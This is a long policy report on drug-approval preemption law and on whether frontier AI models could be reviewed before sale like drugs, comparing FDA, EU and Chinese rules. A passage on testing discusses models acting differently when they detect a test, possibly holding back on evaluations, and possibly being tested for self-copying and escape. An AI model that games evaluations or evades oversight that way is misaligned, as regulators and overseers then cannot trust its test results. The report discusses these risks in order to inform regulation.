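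The Court explained what that meant in *Albrecht*, which concerned Merck's bone drug Fosamax. Hundreds of patients said Merck should have warned them about unusual fractures of the thigh bone. The FDA had rejected a warning Merck proposed, but the patients argued that Merck had misdescribed the injuries as minor stress fractures. The Court said a company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told the company it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this.

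Patients who take generic drugs are usually less able to sue. Gladys Mensing developed a lasting movement disorder after taking a generic version of the stomach drug Reglan for several years. A generic drug's label must match the brand-name label, so the maker could not have added a warning on its own. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that federal law therefore blocked her claim. Mensing could have sued if her pharmacist had given her the brand-name drug, and the majority admitted that this distinction would make little sense to her.

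About nine in ten American prescriptions are for generics, so *Levine* protects far fewer patients than it first seems to. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic companies update their own warnings, but dropped the plan in 2018. California lets patients who took a generic sue the brand-name company that wrote the label, though most other courts have refused to allow such suits.

### Roundup and the 2026 ruling

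The latest case concerned a pesticide, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must register before sale. John Durnell had used Monsanto's weed killer Roundup for two decades when doctors diagnosed him with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned of a cancer risk, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026).

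On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the judgment by 7 to 2. The pesticide law bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) quotes the Court's reasoning that Durnell's claim would require Monsanto to add a cancer warning to the label. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, stresses that the EPA had approved the label without one. Durnell's side made the serious counterargument that federal law also forbids misleading pesticide labels, so a state claim might merely repeat a federal duty. The National Agricultural Law Center notes that two federal appeals courts had ruled against preemption and one in favor.

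Lawyers disagree about how broadly the decision applies. Dechert, another law firm, thinks it applies to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, which are covered by similar preemption clauses. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) treats it as an application of the pesticide law. The narrower reading seems safer for injury claims, because the clauses for over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics expressly preserve product liability suits. The ruling also leaves *Levine* in place, since prescription drugs have no such preemption clause.

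Monsanto had not escaped all payment. A $7.25 billion settlement of other Roundup claims had a judge's preliminary approval when the Court ruled.

### Should approval protect the seller?

The best argument for a liability shield is that the regulator has weighed a product's benefits and risks for everyone who might use it, while a jury sees only someone the product hurt. Justice Antonin Scalia made this point in *Riegel*, noting that the patients who benefit from a device are not in the courtroom. Supporters of preemption add that companies facing the courts of fifty states may put so many warnings on their labels that doctors overlook the important ones. Juries, or the fear of them, can do damage, as when lawsuits drove makers of the DTP vaccine out of the market.

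Opponents reply that the agency often lacks the information a jury would have. In *Levine*, the Court noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that companies have better access to information about their own products, especially about risks that emerge after sale. If approval fully protects a company from liability, the company also has less reason to investigate those risks quickly.

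Whether a jury's verdict overrules the regulator depends largely on whether the regulator considered the danger in question. If the FDA approved a sleeping capsule after trials in which nobody's liver failed, its experts never decided that better sleep was worth the liver damage, so a jury that later finds the warning inadequate is not overruling them. The jury would be overruling the FDA if the agency had studied the liver injuries and refused to allow a warning about them.

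*Albrecht* comes close to drawing the line there. *Riegel* does not, because it protects approved devices even against most claims about dangers discovered later. *Durnell* falls between them. The EPA had assessed the evidence on cancer, but Monsanto did not have to show that the agency had refused a warning.

### Weaker forms of protection

Legislators who want approval to count for something in court have options short of full preemption.

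| Rule | What a company gains by complying with federal requirements |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | Evidence that it was careful, which the jury can reject |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court presumes that the product or warning was adequate until the plaintiff proves otherwise |
| Compliance defense | The company wins unless an exception applies, such as fraud on the regulator |
| Full preemption | Federal law blocks the state claim, and states cannot restore it |

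States can adopt or repeal the middle two rules. Starting in 1996, Michigan gave companies a compliance defense for FDA-approved drugs, with exceptions for fraud and bribery. The law largely kept residents from joining suits such as those over Vioxx, and the state repealed it in 2023.

Texas law presumes that a drug company gave adequate warnings if the FDA approved them. A patient can overcome the presumption by showing that the company withheld important information from the agency. This exception seems to create a better incentive than a complete shield, because a company keeps its protection only if it tells the regulator what it knows. In practice, the presumption is much harder to overcome than the statute suggests, because a federal appeals court held in 2012 that patients cannot use the exception unless the FDA itself has found fraud. The FDA is unlikely to have found fraud if the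 company successfully deceived it.

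## Whether an AI model can be approved like a drug

Approval before sale is useful only if the regulator can learn something about the product before people use it, as it usually can with drugs. Supporters of an "FDA for AI" want a government agency to review frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, in the same way. A company makes a frontier model in a "training run", in which a learning program processes enormous amounts of text and other data. The resulting model can answer questions, write computer code, and work as an "agent" that carries out tasks online by itself.

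Drug approval depends on several conditions. The product stays the same after it is tested, and the company states what it is for. Trials measure an agreed result and give a fair idea of what will happen in ordinary use. Most of the possible harm comes only after the product goes on sale, and the agency knows enough to judge the evidence. Frontier models meet all of these conditions less well than drugs do, and some of them much less well.

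### Four studies of the analogy

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) was an early and influential proposal. Tutt, a government lawyer, was thinking mainly of software that learns from data to drive cars, diagnose patients or run power grids. He compared this software to drugs because experts often cannot predict what either will do, or explain it afterward. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, applied the idea to general-purpose models. It drew on interviews with 20 experts and compared the models mainly to the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices.

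Two later works are more doubtful. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) came out of a meeting of specialists in drugs and AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) listed the conditions that make drug approval workable and checked whether frontier AI meets them. Carpenter is the political scientist who studied the FDA's reputation and review deadlines.

| Work | What it takes from the FDA | What it rejects or doubts |
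|---|---|---|
| Tutt | Approval of the most opaque and dangerous algorithms, each for an intended use | Leaving the problem to lawsuits, the states or existing agencies |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Approval before wide release, with the burden of proof on the developer | Relying on one checkpoint, since risks can arise before and after it |
| AI Now Institute | Proof that a product works, and the power to make companies produce evidence | Drug-style approval of general-purpose models; it takes no position on a new agency |
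| Carpenter and Ezell | The link between required tests and a veto | The assumption that AI already meets the conditions for it |

### A fixed product

Every properly made batch of a sleeping pill contains the same active ingredient, so a trial of one batch is evidence about the next. The FDA can also combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug.

An AI model can change the day after it is tested. Its developer, and often its customers, can train it further on new examples (fine-tuning) or connect it to tools such as a web browser. Carpenter and Ezell point out that either change can alter the risk, and that nobody has settled when a modified model becomes a new product. Reports of harm are also harder to combine, because two customers may be using quite different versions.

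An agency could approve a particular version with particular tools and safeguards, and require the company to report any changes. It would then need a quick route for minor updates, probably a comparison with the approved version. The FDA's 510(k) route for devices works this way, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that it allows "predicate creep", a gradual drift away from the original device. If a developer updates a model every few weeks, the model could drift from the approved version much faster than a pacemaker would.

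### A stated use

The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, and Tutt wanted algorithms to pass a similar test of safety and effectiveness for their intended use. Under one of his sample standards, the maker of a self-driving car would have to show, with 95% confidence, that its software has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American driving in 2012. By the 3/n rule for trials with no failures, that would take about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. That is a lot of driving, but the company would know what it had to prove. Tutt would also allow approval for highways only, with penalties for using the software elsewhere.

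A frontier model has many uses, such as explaining algebra, drafting contracts and looking for weaknesses in a company's network. The AI Now Institute notes that makers of general-purpose systems seldom make claims specific enough to test. It thinks FDA-style review fits finished applications better, such as a program that ranks job applicants, because a reviewer can check whether the program picks good workers and treats people fairly. It would require documentation of the underlying model, including its training data, so that reviewers know what an application is built on. It suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for the models themselves.

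Reviewing applications of AI can also protect people who did not buy the product but are often the ones at risk. An employer chooses the program that ranks job applicants, and the applicants may not know it exists. Reputation and customer choice protect such people poorly, so they may need a regulator more than the buyers do.

A review of finished applications would miss dangerous help that users can get directly from a general-purpose model, such as help breaking into computers, because nobody would submit that use for approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore proposes examining the model itself for dangers that cut across uses, and leaving dangers that depend on the setting to the agencies that already oversee fields such as medicine and finance. This seems better than reviewing only finished applications. Unlike the FDA, though, the model's reviewer would have no particular benefit,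 such as better sleep, to weigh against the danger.

### Something to measure

Some AI systems could have an endpoint as clear as a drug trial's. Tutt's sample standard for software that screens job applicants requires 95% confidence that the applicants it favors don't underrepresent any legally protected group by more than 20%. For general-purpose models, the clearest endpoint is perhaps in cybersecurity, where testers can build a simulated company network and record whether a model takes it over without human help. According to the AI Now Institute, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that models be tested for the ability to copy themselves and escape onto the internet.

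Results like these are easy to record, but a regulator would find it harder to decide from them whether a model that broke into a network may be sold, and with what safeguards. Tests run with the model's safeguards off and the network undefended show what the model can do, but not what an ordinary customer could get from it or what an attacker could achieve against a company that defends its network. The skill that lets a model break in also helps companies find and fix their own weaknesses.

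In 2026, after government safety concerns had delayed some releases, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the related complaint that no one knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. This is a fair criticism of a review without a published standard, but it is less persuasive as a reason never to have a review, since the 1938 drug law did not say which tests a company had to run either.

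Drug reviewers had a body of science to draw on. In Carpenter and Ezell's example, toxicologists know that many drugs strain the liver, how to measure the damage and roughly how to estimate its probability. Experts can name some possible disasters from frontier AI but cannot estimate their probability, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Testers mostly look for dangers they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

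### A test that predicts behavior in use

Many tests of AI models are benchmarks, which are scored sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark resembles a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial because it stands in for the outcome people care about. On some biology benchmarks, leading models outperform experts, which has raised fears that the models could help amateurs do dangerous laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. Together, the tasks modeled the work of producing a virus, and participants had to find their own methods. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The rest could also use the leading models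 of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached each of 21 of them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

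The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated how much those models could help a beginner, but much weaker evidence that the models were safe. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

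Eight weeks is short for a drug trial, but the treatment changed in that time. OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks in, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end, and the researchers gave participants both models as they came out. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by December the leading companies had replaced those models several times. A regulator that insisted on trials like this would have to hold each new model back for most of a year or rely on evidence about its predecessors. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

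An AI model may behave differently if it detects a test, whereas a drug acts the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. Models sometimes show signs of recognizing tests. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell raised the possibility that training would teach models to behave well mainly during tests. They also noted that results can mislead if the training data included the test material. They thought realistic trial settings and studies of a model's internal workings might help.

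A larger sample does not solve this. If a model behaves well in all 3,000 test runs, the 3/n rule puts its highest plausible rate of misbehavior at 1 in 1,000, but only in situations that look to the model like those tests. A later Ada Lovelace Institute report concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot establish safety on their own, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

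Current tests are better at proving that an AI model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that breaks into a test network is capable of doing so, but one that fails may have lacked the right tools or instructions, or may have held back. This is a problem for a system based on drug approval, in which the company has to prove safety and missing evidence counts against it.

### Harm before release

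Drugs can also do harm before approval, as experimental thalidomide did in the United States. The FDA now has thirty days to order a hold before human trials begin. Until then, the drug is in a laboratory, where it can hurt very few people.

An AI agent with an internet connection could affect outsiders while its developer is still testing it. For example, an agent asked to break into a practice website might attack a real one by mistake. The owner of that website, unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, has not agreed to take part. An agent that a company uses only internally could do the same kind of damage before the company has sold anything.

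The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA's power over drugs begins with marketing, and that it is unclear what the equivalent would be for AI. A rule that applied only when a company offered a model for sale would not cover testing or internal use. The institute also observes that if building a system for internal use made a business an AI company, Walmart would be one.

Regulation could begin before a model is trained. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants companies to notify the regulator before large training runs. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether training should itself require approval, since someone might steal and use a rejected model, while a rejected drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf. There is no model to test before training, but the regulator could examine the company's security and plans, which would be closer to licensing a firm than to approving a product.

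A closer parallel to permission to test a drug in people would be permission to connect a new model to the internet or use it on the company's own systems for the first time. Before doing either, the company could test the model in isolation, send the regulator the results and a description of its safeguards, and go ahead after a fixed time unless the regulator ordered a hold. This rule would cover later testing and internal use, though a reviewer might still miss the danger. It would also be a real burden because developers use new versions internally all the time. It would therefore make sense only for models that had already shown dangerous abilities in isolated tests.

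After that, the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests releasing a model in stages, first to a small group such as vetted researchers and later to everyone. This borrows the most useful feature of drug trials, which is to expose more people only as evidence accumulates.

### A regulator able to judge

The FDA has about 18,000 employees and a budget of around $8 billion, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The companies that build frontier models have most of the expertise on them, and an agency that depended on those companies for advice could easily adopt their views. The institute proposes funding independent reviewers with mandatory fees from developers. It acknowledges the lack of standards but argues that the FDA also learned by reviewing products, so an AI regulator could begin by demanding documents and exploratory tests, and set firm thresholds later.

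Carpenter and Ezell agree that regulators can learn this way, and note that drug regulation took most of a century to develop. But they warn that gradual learning works badly if the first serious accident is hard to recover from. They think the greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules on testing and release, and the lack of anything like medicine's large samples and well-defined risks. They conclude only that the conditions for approval may not exist yet. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which supports approval for frontier models, recommends that governments lay groundwork before imposing it.

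The skeptics are still attracted to the veto's effect on companies. The AI Now Institute argues that large technology firms treat fines as a budget item but could not treat a sales ban that way. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company behaves well in front of the FDA because it will soon need approval for its next product. That incentive should be at least as strong for a company that releases several models a year.

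### Large firms, foreign models and open weights

Approval could protect the companies that are already ahead. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay on Substack, argues that big firms can pay for compliance teams and withstand long delays, while startups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. Writers more sympathetic to regulation largely concede this. The AI Now Institute calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition. Small American drug firms suffered most after 1962.

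The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users. That would work for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but not for a model that can break into networks, because one attacker with a copy may be enough to cause serious harm. Exempting weaker models would be safer than exempting smaller companies. Because frontier models are so expensive to train, approval requirements would then fall mainly on rich firms, at least until cheaper training methods let smaller ones catch up.

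The Substack essay also argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medical treatment, since it could slow progress across the whole economy. The breadth of that loss is a serious concern, but people can keep using older models while a regulator reviews a new one, so they lose only the improvement, and only during the delay. A patient waiting for the first effective treatment for a fatal disease has no such substitute.

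Foreign developers are harder to regulate. A government can bar a foreign company from selling its model in the country, but it cannot stop criminals abroad from using that model against targets at home. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international rules matter far more for AI than for medicine. They are somewhat hopeful because large training runs need huge data centers, so the owners of the computers can notice them. They also point out that countries did not compete to loosen drug regulation, as some had feared, and that Europe moved toward the stricter American standards.

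Without common rules across countries, refusing to approve a model may only delay the release of its capabilities. Suppose a regulator blocks a model and a foreign laboratory releases an equally capable one six months later. The delay could still help if software makers used it to fix the weaknesses the model would have found. But a regulator that refuses a dangerous drug usually expects to keep it off the market permanently.

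The difficulty is greatest with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download the model and remove its safeguards or modify it in other ways. In 1937 inspectors recovered nearly all of the elixir that Massengill had shipped, but nobody can recover a file after thousands of people have copied it. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes requiring hosting sites to take down harmful models, which would prevent some new downloads but would not remove existing copies. The case for review before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models, and the reviewer would have to judge them as if their safeguards were already gone. A government could enforce a review requirement against developers in its own country, but it would have little power over a foreign laboratory that posted its weights online.

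## Where AI products already face checks before sale

The FDA reviews medical devices that contain AI before sale, the European Union's AI Act sets conditions for selling high-risk systems, and China tests chatbots before they launch. These checks differ in who examines the product and in whether a company may sell it if the regulator does nothing.

### AI medical devices at the FDA

Most AI medical devices are programs that help doctors interpret scans or other measurements, for example by flagging a possible stroke. Their makers follow the device rules that Congress first wrote in 1976. A program that does much the same job as an older one can use the 510(k) route. If no comparable device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can request a De Novo classification, and later products can use its device as their comparison. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval. On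 all three routes, the company cannot sell the device until the FDA authorizes it.

By June 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI devices, according to *AEGIS*, an article on monitoring them after sale. The trade magazine 24x7 reports an American Hospital Association estimate that more than 96% of AI devices came through the FDA's 510(k) route. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that this route does not require tests on new patients. A company can often test its program on stored scans with known diagnoses instead.

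In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorized and found no published clinical validation for 226. Companies had tested 148 prospectively, meaning on patients enrolled for the purpose, but only 22 in a randomized trial.

A company can use stored scans to measure an AI program's accuracy on thousands of cases without putting anyone at risk. No comparable shortcut would test a drug as well. But stored scans cannot show whether doctors will trust the program too much or whether patients will be better off.

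Recall studies suggest that companies may recall AI medical devices more often when the devices have no reported clinical performance study. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices (4.8%), a median of 1.2 years after authorization. Only 13 of the 43 had such a study, whereas about half of all AI devices have one, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. On those figures, companies recalled about 3% of the devices with a study and 7% of those without.

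This does not prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls, since the two groups may differ in other ways and some recalls are minor software fixes. The count also misses some failures. *AEGIS* notes that companies do not have to report a gradual loss of accuracy to the FDA.

Many health products that use AI face no FDA review. The agency does not oversee general chatbots, although many people ask them for medical advice. In January 2026 it relaxed its requirements for software that supports doctors' decisions (Goodman and Morgan, 2026, *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*). Some companies avoid medical claims so that their products do not count as devices, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2026). The FDA also runs a pilot program, TEMPO, that exempts some digital health products from premarket authorization while their makers collect data on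 real patients. One participant offers telephone therapy with an AI voice, MedTech Dive reports.

### How a cleared program can change

Companies generally "lock" an AI device once the FDA has authorized it, so it does not keep learning from new patients. A significant change may require a new submission. The main way to avoid a new submission is a predetermined change control plan, in which the company lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without asking again.

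The FDA authorized Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, together with a plan for updating it. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, an updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease it correctly clears). The company had to keep the patients used for training separate from those used for the final test, and confirm that the new version did no worse than the old one in particular groups of patients.

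Such a plan partly solves the problem of deciding when a modified model has become a new product, because the FDA approves the company's test for this in advance. The company then applies the test itself, which leaves some room for self-serving judgments. Software changes are already a notable cause of AI device recalls, according to *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*.

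Plans for future changes to a device are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024. They cover only changes that a company can foresee. That is reasonable for a program with one task, but the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot predict what its next version will be able to do.

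### Testing a program as if it were a doctor

The Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device using generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a possible exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. In UpDoc, a language model talks to patients, but fixed rules govern the medical decisions. Whether it counts may depend on how one defines a generative AI device.

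On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate these devices. It proposed to judge their risk on two scales. One is how independently the software acts, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, divides into four levels:

- giving information without directing the user, such as a score for heart disease risk;
- directing the user to act, for example by telling a patient to go to an emergency room;
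- acting under a clinician's supervision;
- acting entirely by itself.

The other scale is how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, but advice about an insulin dose ranks high, even though both are only information. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

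The FDA would look at what the software does in practice. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not lower its risk. A chatbot that begins with general information may give increasingly specific instructions as the conversation goes on, so reviewers would test whole conversations. They would count both unnecessary trips to the emergency room and failures to send people who need to go as harms.

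A generative system can receive so many different questions, and answer each in so many ways, that nobody can test them all. The FDA observed that medical schools and licensing boards have the same problem with doctors, and proposed a "competency-based" assessment modeled on how they solve it. The company would first run the finished device through benchmarks covering ten areas, including clinical knowledge, dose calculations, recognition of emergencies and performance for different groups of patients. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using one or more of these methods:

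| Method | What happens |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device handles records from past patients |
| Shadow deployment | It works alongside clinicians, who do not see its answers |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors consult it |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its answers in real cases |
| Prospective study | Researchers test it on new patients, sometimes in a randomized trial |

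Riskier devices would need stronger evidence, but not all of them would need a prospective study. When a question has no single right answer, the FDA might compare the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician.

The comparison with doctors is useful but can mislead, because an examiner can assume that a student who correctly diagnoses a rare disease can also read a chart, while an AI system may do the harder task and fail the easier one. Benchmark scores can also overstate what people achieve with a model's help, as they did in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Shadow deployment is probably the most valuable of the cheaper methods, because it tests the system on current patients in the ordinary confusion of a clinic, and a wrong answer cannot hurt anyone.

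### Less evidence before sale, more after

The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if the company monitored the device closely afterward. The company might periodically repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining accuracy. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares applications for such devices, strongly favors this approach. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a device at one moment and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything.

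Monitoring is easier for software than for drugs, because the company can record every answer. But drug companies have often been slow to finish the studies that the FDA requested after approval. Accepting less review before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward seems safe only if authorization expires when the monitoring stops. Lenz, who advises device companies, writes that the FDA has suggested similar arrangements but has been reluctant to adopt them.

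Many companies will build devices on a model from another developer, which may update it without warning. The FDA would therefore evaluate the finished device and ask the maker how it would detect updates to the model. It also suggested a voluntary file in which the model's developer could confidentially describe its training data, known weaknesses and safeguards, though this would not amount to approval of the model. So even in medicine, the FDA is not proposing to review general-purpose models themselves.

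The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices is not binding. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA did not say how its two scales relate to the three existing device classes. The FDA also left open whether it would need new legal powers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The agency published its first discussion paper on changes to AI devices in 2019 and accepted its first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had authorized such plans.

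### Disagreement over the FDA's plan

Patients, health care providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026), and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that they disagreed about the agency's approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported using the two scales to guide how much evidence a company needs, but not as a new system of classes. It warned that companies would design products to fall just below any sharp line. It also objected to the word "competency" and wanted tests of specific tasks, because passing an exam might suggest a general ability that the device lacks. This last objection should also appeal to people who want stricter rules, although the Chamber has an obvious interest in lighter ones.

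The Chamber also opposed treating software for patients as riskier than software for doctors. It argued that a tool that prepares questions for the next appointment is safer than one that changes a dose today. That is true, but when a patient and a doctor get the same advice from software, the patient is less likely to notice a mistake.

The AMA, the main American doctors' association, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. Medical specialists and industry had disagreed more sharply in an earlier consultation. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the routes to market updated. MedTech Dive reports that when the FDA asked separately about monitoring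 AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and companies opposed new requirements.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress write separate rules for AI that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. This AI would still be regulated, but it would not have to meet the rules for commercial devices. These hospitals have the experts and patient records to test a model, and they bear some of the consequences if it fails. The case for separate rules is weaker when a small hospital borrows the model later.

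Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter would go further than the FDA in treating AI like a clinician. They want a new federal office to license clinical AI, especially systems that plan and carry out tasks without supervision.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers far more than medicine, but for most high-risk systems the maker does the checking. The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is AI for listed uses, such as choosing job applicants, grading students and deciding who gets credit. The second is AI in products that already need outside certification under EU safety law, including many medical devices.

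The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a "conformity assessment" before selling it, to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider has to manage risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and security. For nearly all the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself, and no official has to read the documents before the system is sold. The provider then signs a declaration, puts a "CE" mark on the product and registers it in an EU database.

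Systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits are a partial exception, because their providers need an outside assessor unless they follow recognized technical standards.

Lawmakers relied on self-assessment partly because few outside certifiers had experience with AI. EU law also lets the makers of many ordinary products, including most toys, certify themselves. Authorities can later inspect a system, order it off the market and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide sales, whichever is higher for a large company. The EU therefore sets a safety standard but enforces it after sale, backed by a Product Liability Directive that now covers software. A provider can also conclude that its system is exempt because it poses no significant risk, for instance if it only performs a narrow clerical step. This resembles the GRAS exemption for food ingredients,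 although the provider must document its reasons.

Under the EU's device law, the maker of a medical device with more than minimal risk generally needs a certificate from a "notified body" before selling it. A notified body is a testing organization, usually private, that a government has authorized. The AI Act adds to what the notified body must examine.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider described the change in the original one. The Act does not specify how detailed that description must be. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessment leads many makers to sell a version that does not change. It also reports that a proposed change to EU device law would introduce plans like the FDA's.

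Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must document how they made each model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

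Under a voluntary code of practice, developers also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by about the time of release, but they do not have to wait for a reply. The Commission can later demand information, test the model itself or order its withdrawal.

The EU has also postponed much of the Act through amendments proposed in November 2025 and agreed in 2026. The rules for listed high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products a year later, but the technical standards were not ready.

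| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as some forms of social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for AI in regulated products |

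In December 2026 an employer in the EU could still buy an applicant-ranking program that had not gone through the AI Act's conformity assessment.

### China's filing system

China requires something closer to approval for chatbots and other generative AI services. Under rules that took effect on August 15, 2023, providers must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, if they offer a service to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots.

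The provider first tests the service. It then sends the regulator's provincial office the results, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and details of its training data. Officials try out the model, and the national office reviews the case. A successful provider receives a filing number that it must display. Although the procedure is officially a "filing", a company normally cannot launch if it hears nothing back. Products that only connect to a model that has already passed can use a simpler registration procedure.

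A technical standard issued in 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks. They include undermining state power or "core socialist values", discrimination, stealing trade secrets and violating privacy. The provider must meet numerical targets:

| What the provider tests | Required result |
|---|---|
| At least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data | At least 96% acceptable |
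| Answers to at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | It refuses no more than 5% |

The last target is sensible, because without it a company could pass by making a chatbot that refused nearly everything. But the tests mostly check a model's answers, and are a poor guide to whether it could break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. A 90% pass rate would also be far too low for dangers like those.

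The regulator had listed 302 filed services by the end of 2024 and 611 by November 2025, an increase of about 30 a month. Approval has therefore not kept large numbers of products off the market, though the totals exclude services whose developers gave up.

Some evidence suggests that these checks delay releases. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the public until August 31, after the new rules had taken effect. Part of that wait was for the rules themselves. In 2024 the *Financial Times* quoted an employee of a Hangzhou AI company whose model had failed its first review for unclear reasons. It passed the second time, but the process took months. Nobody seems to have measured the typical delay or how much it harms users.

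The rules exempt development and internal use that do not involve a public service in China, so a developer could train a dangerous model, use it internally or offer it only abroad without this review.

### How close they come to drug approval

| Product | Who checks it | Standard | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug in the United States | FDA | Safe and effective, usually shown in trials on patients | It stays off the market |
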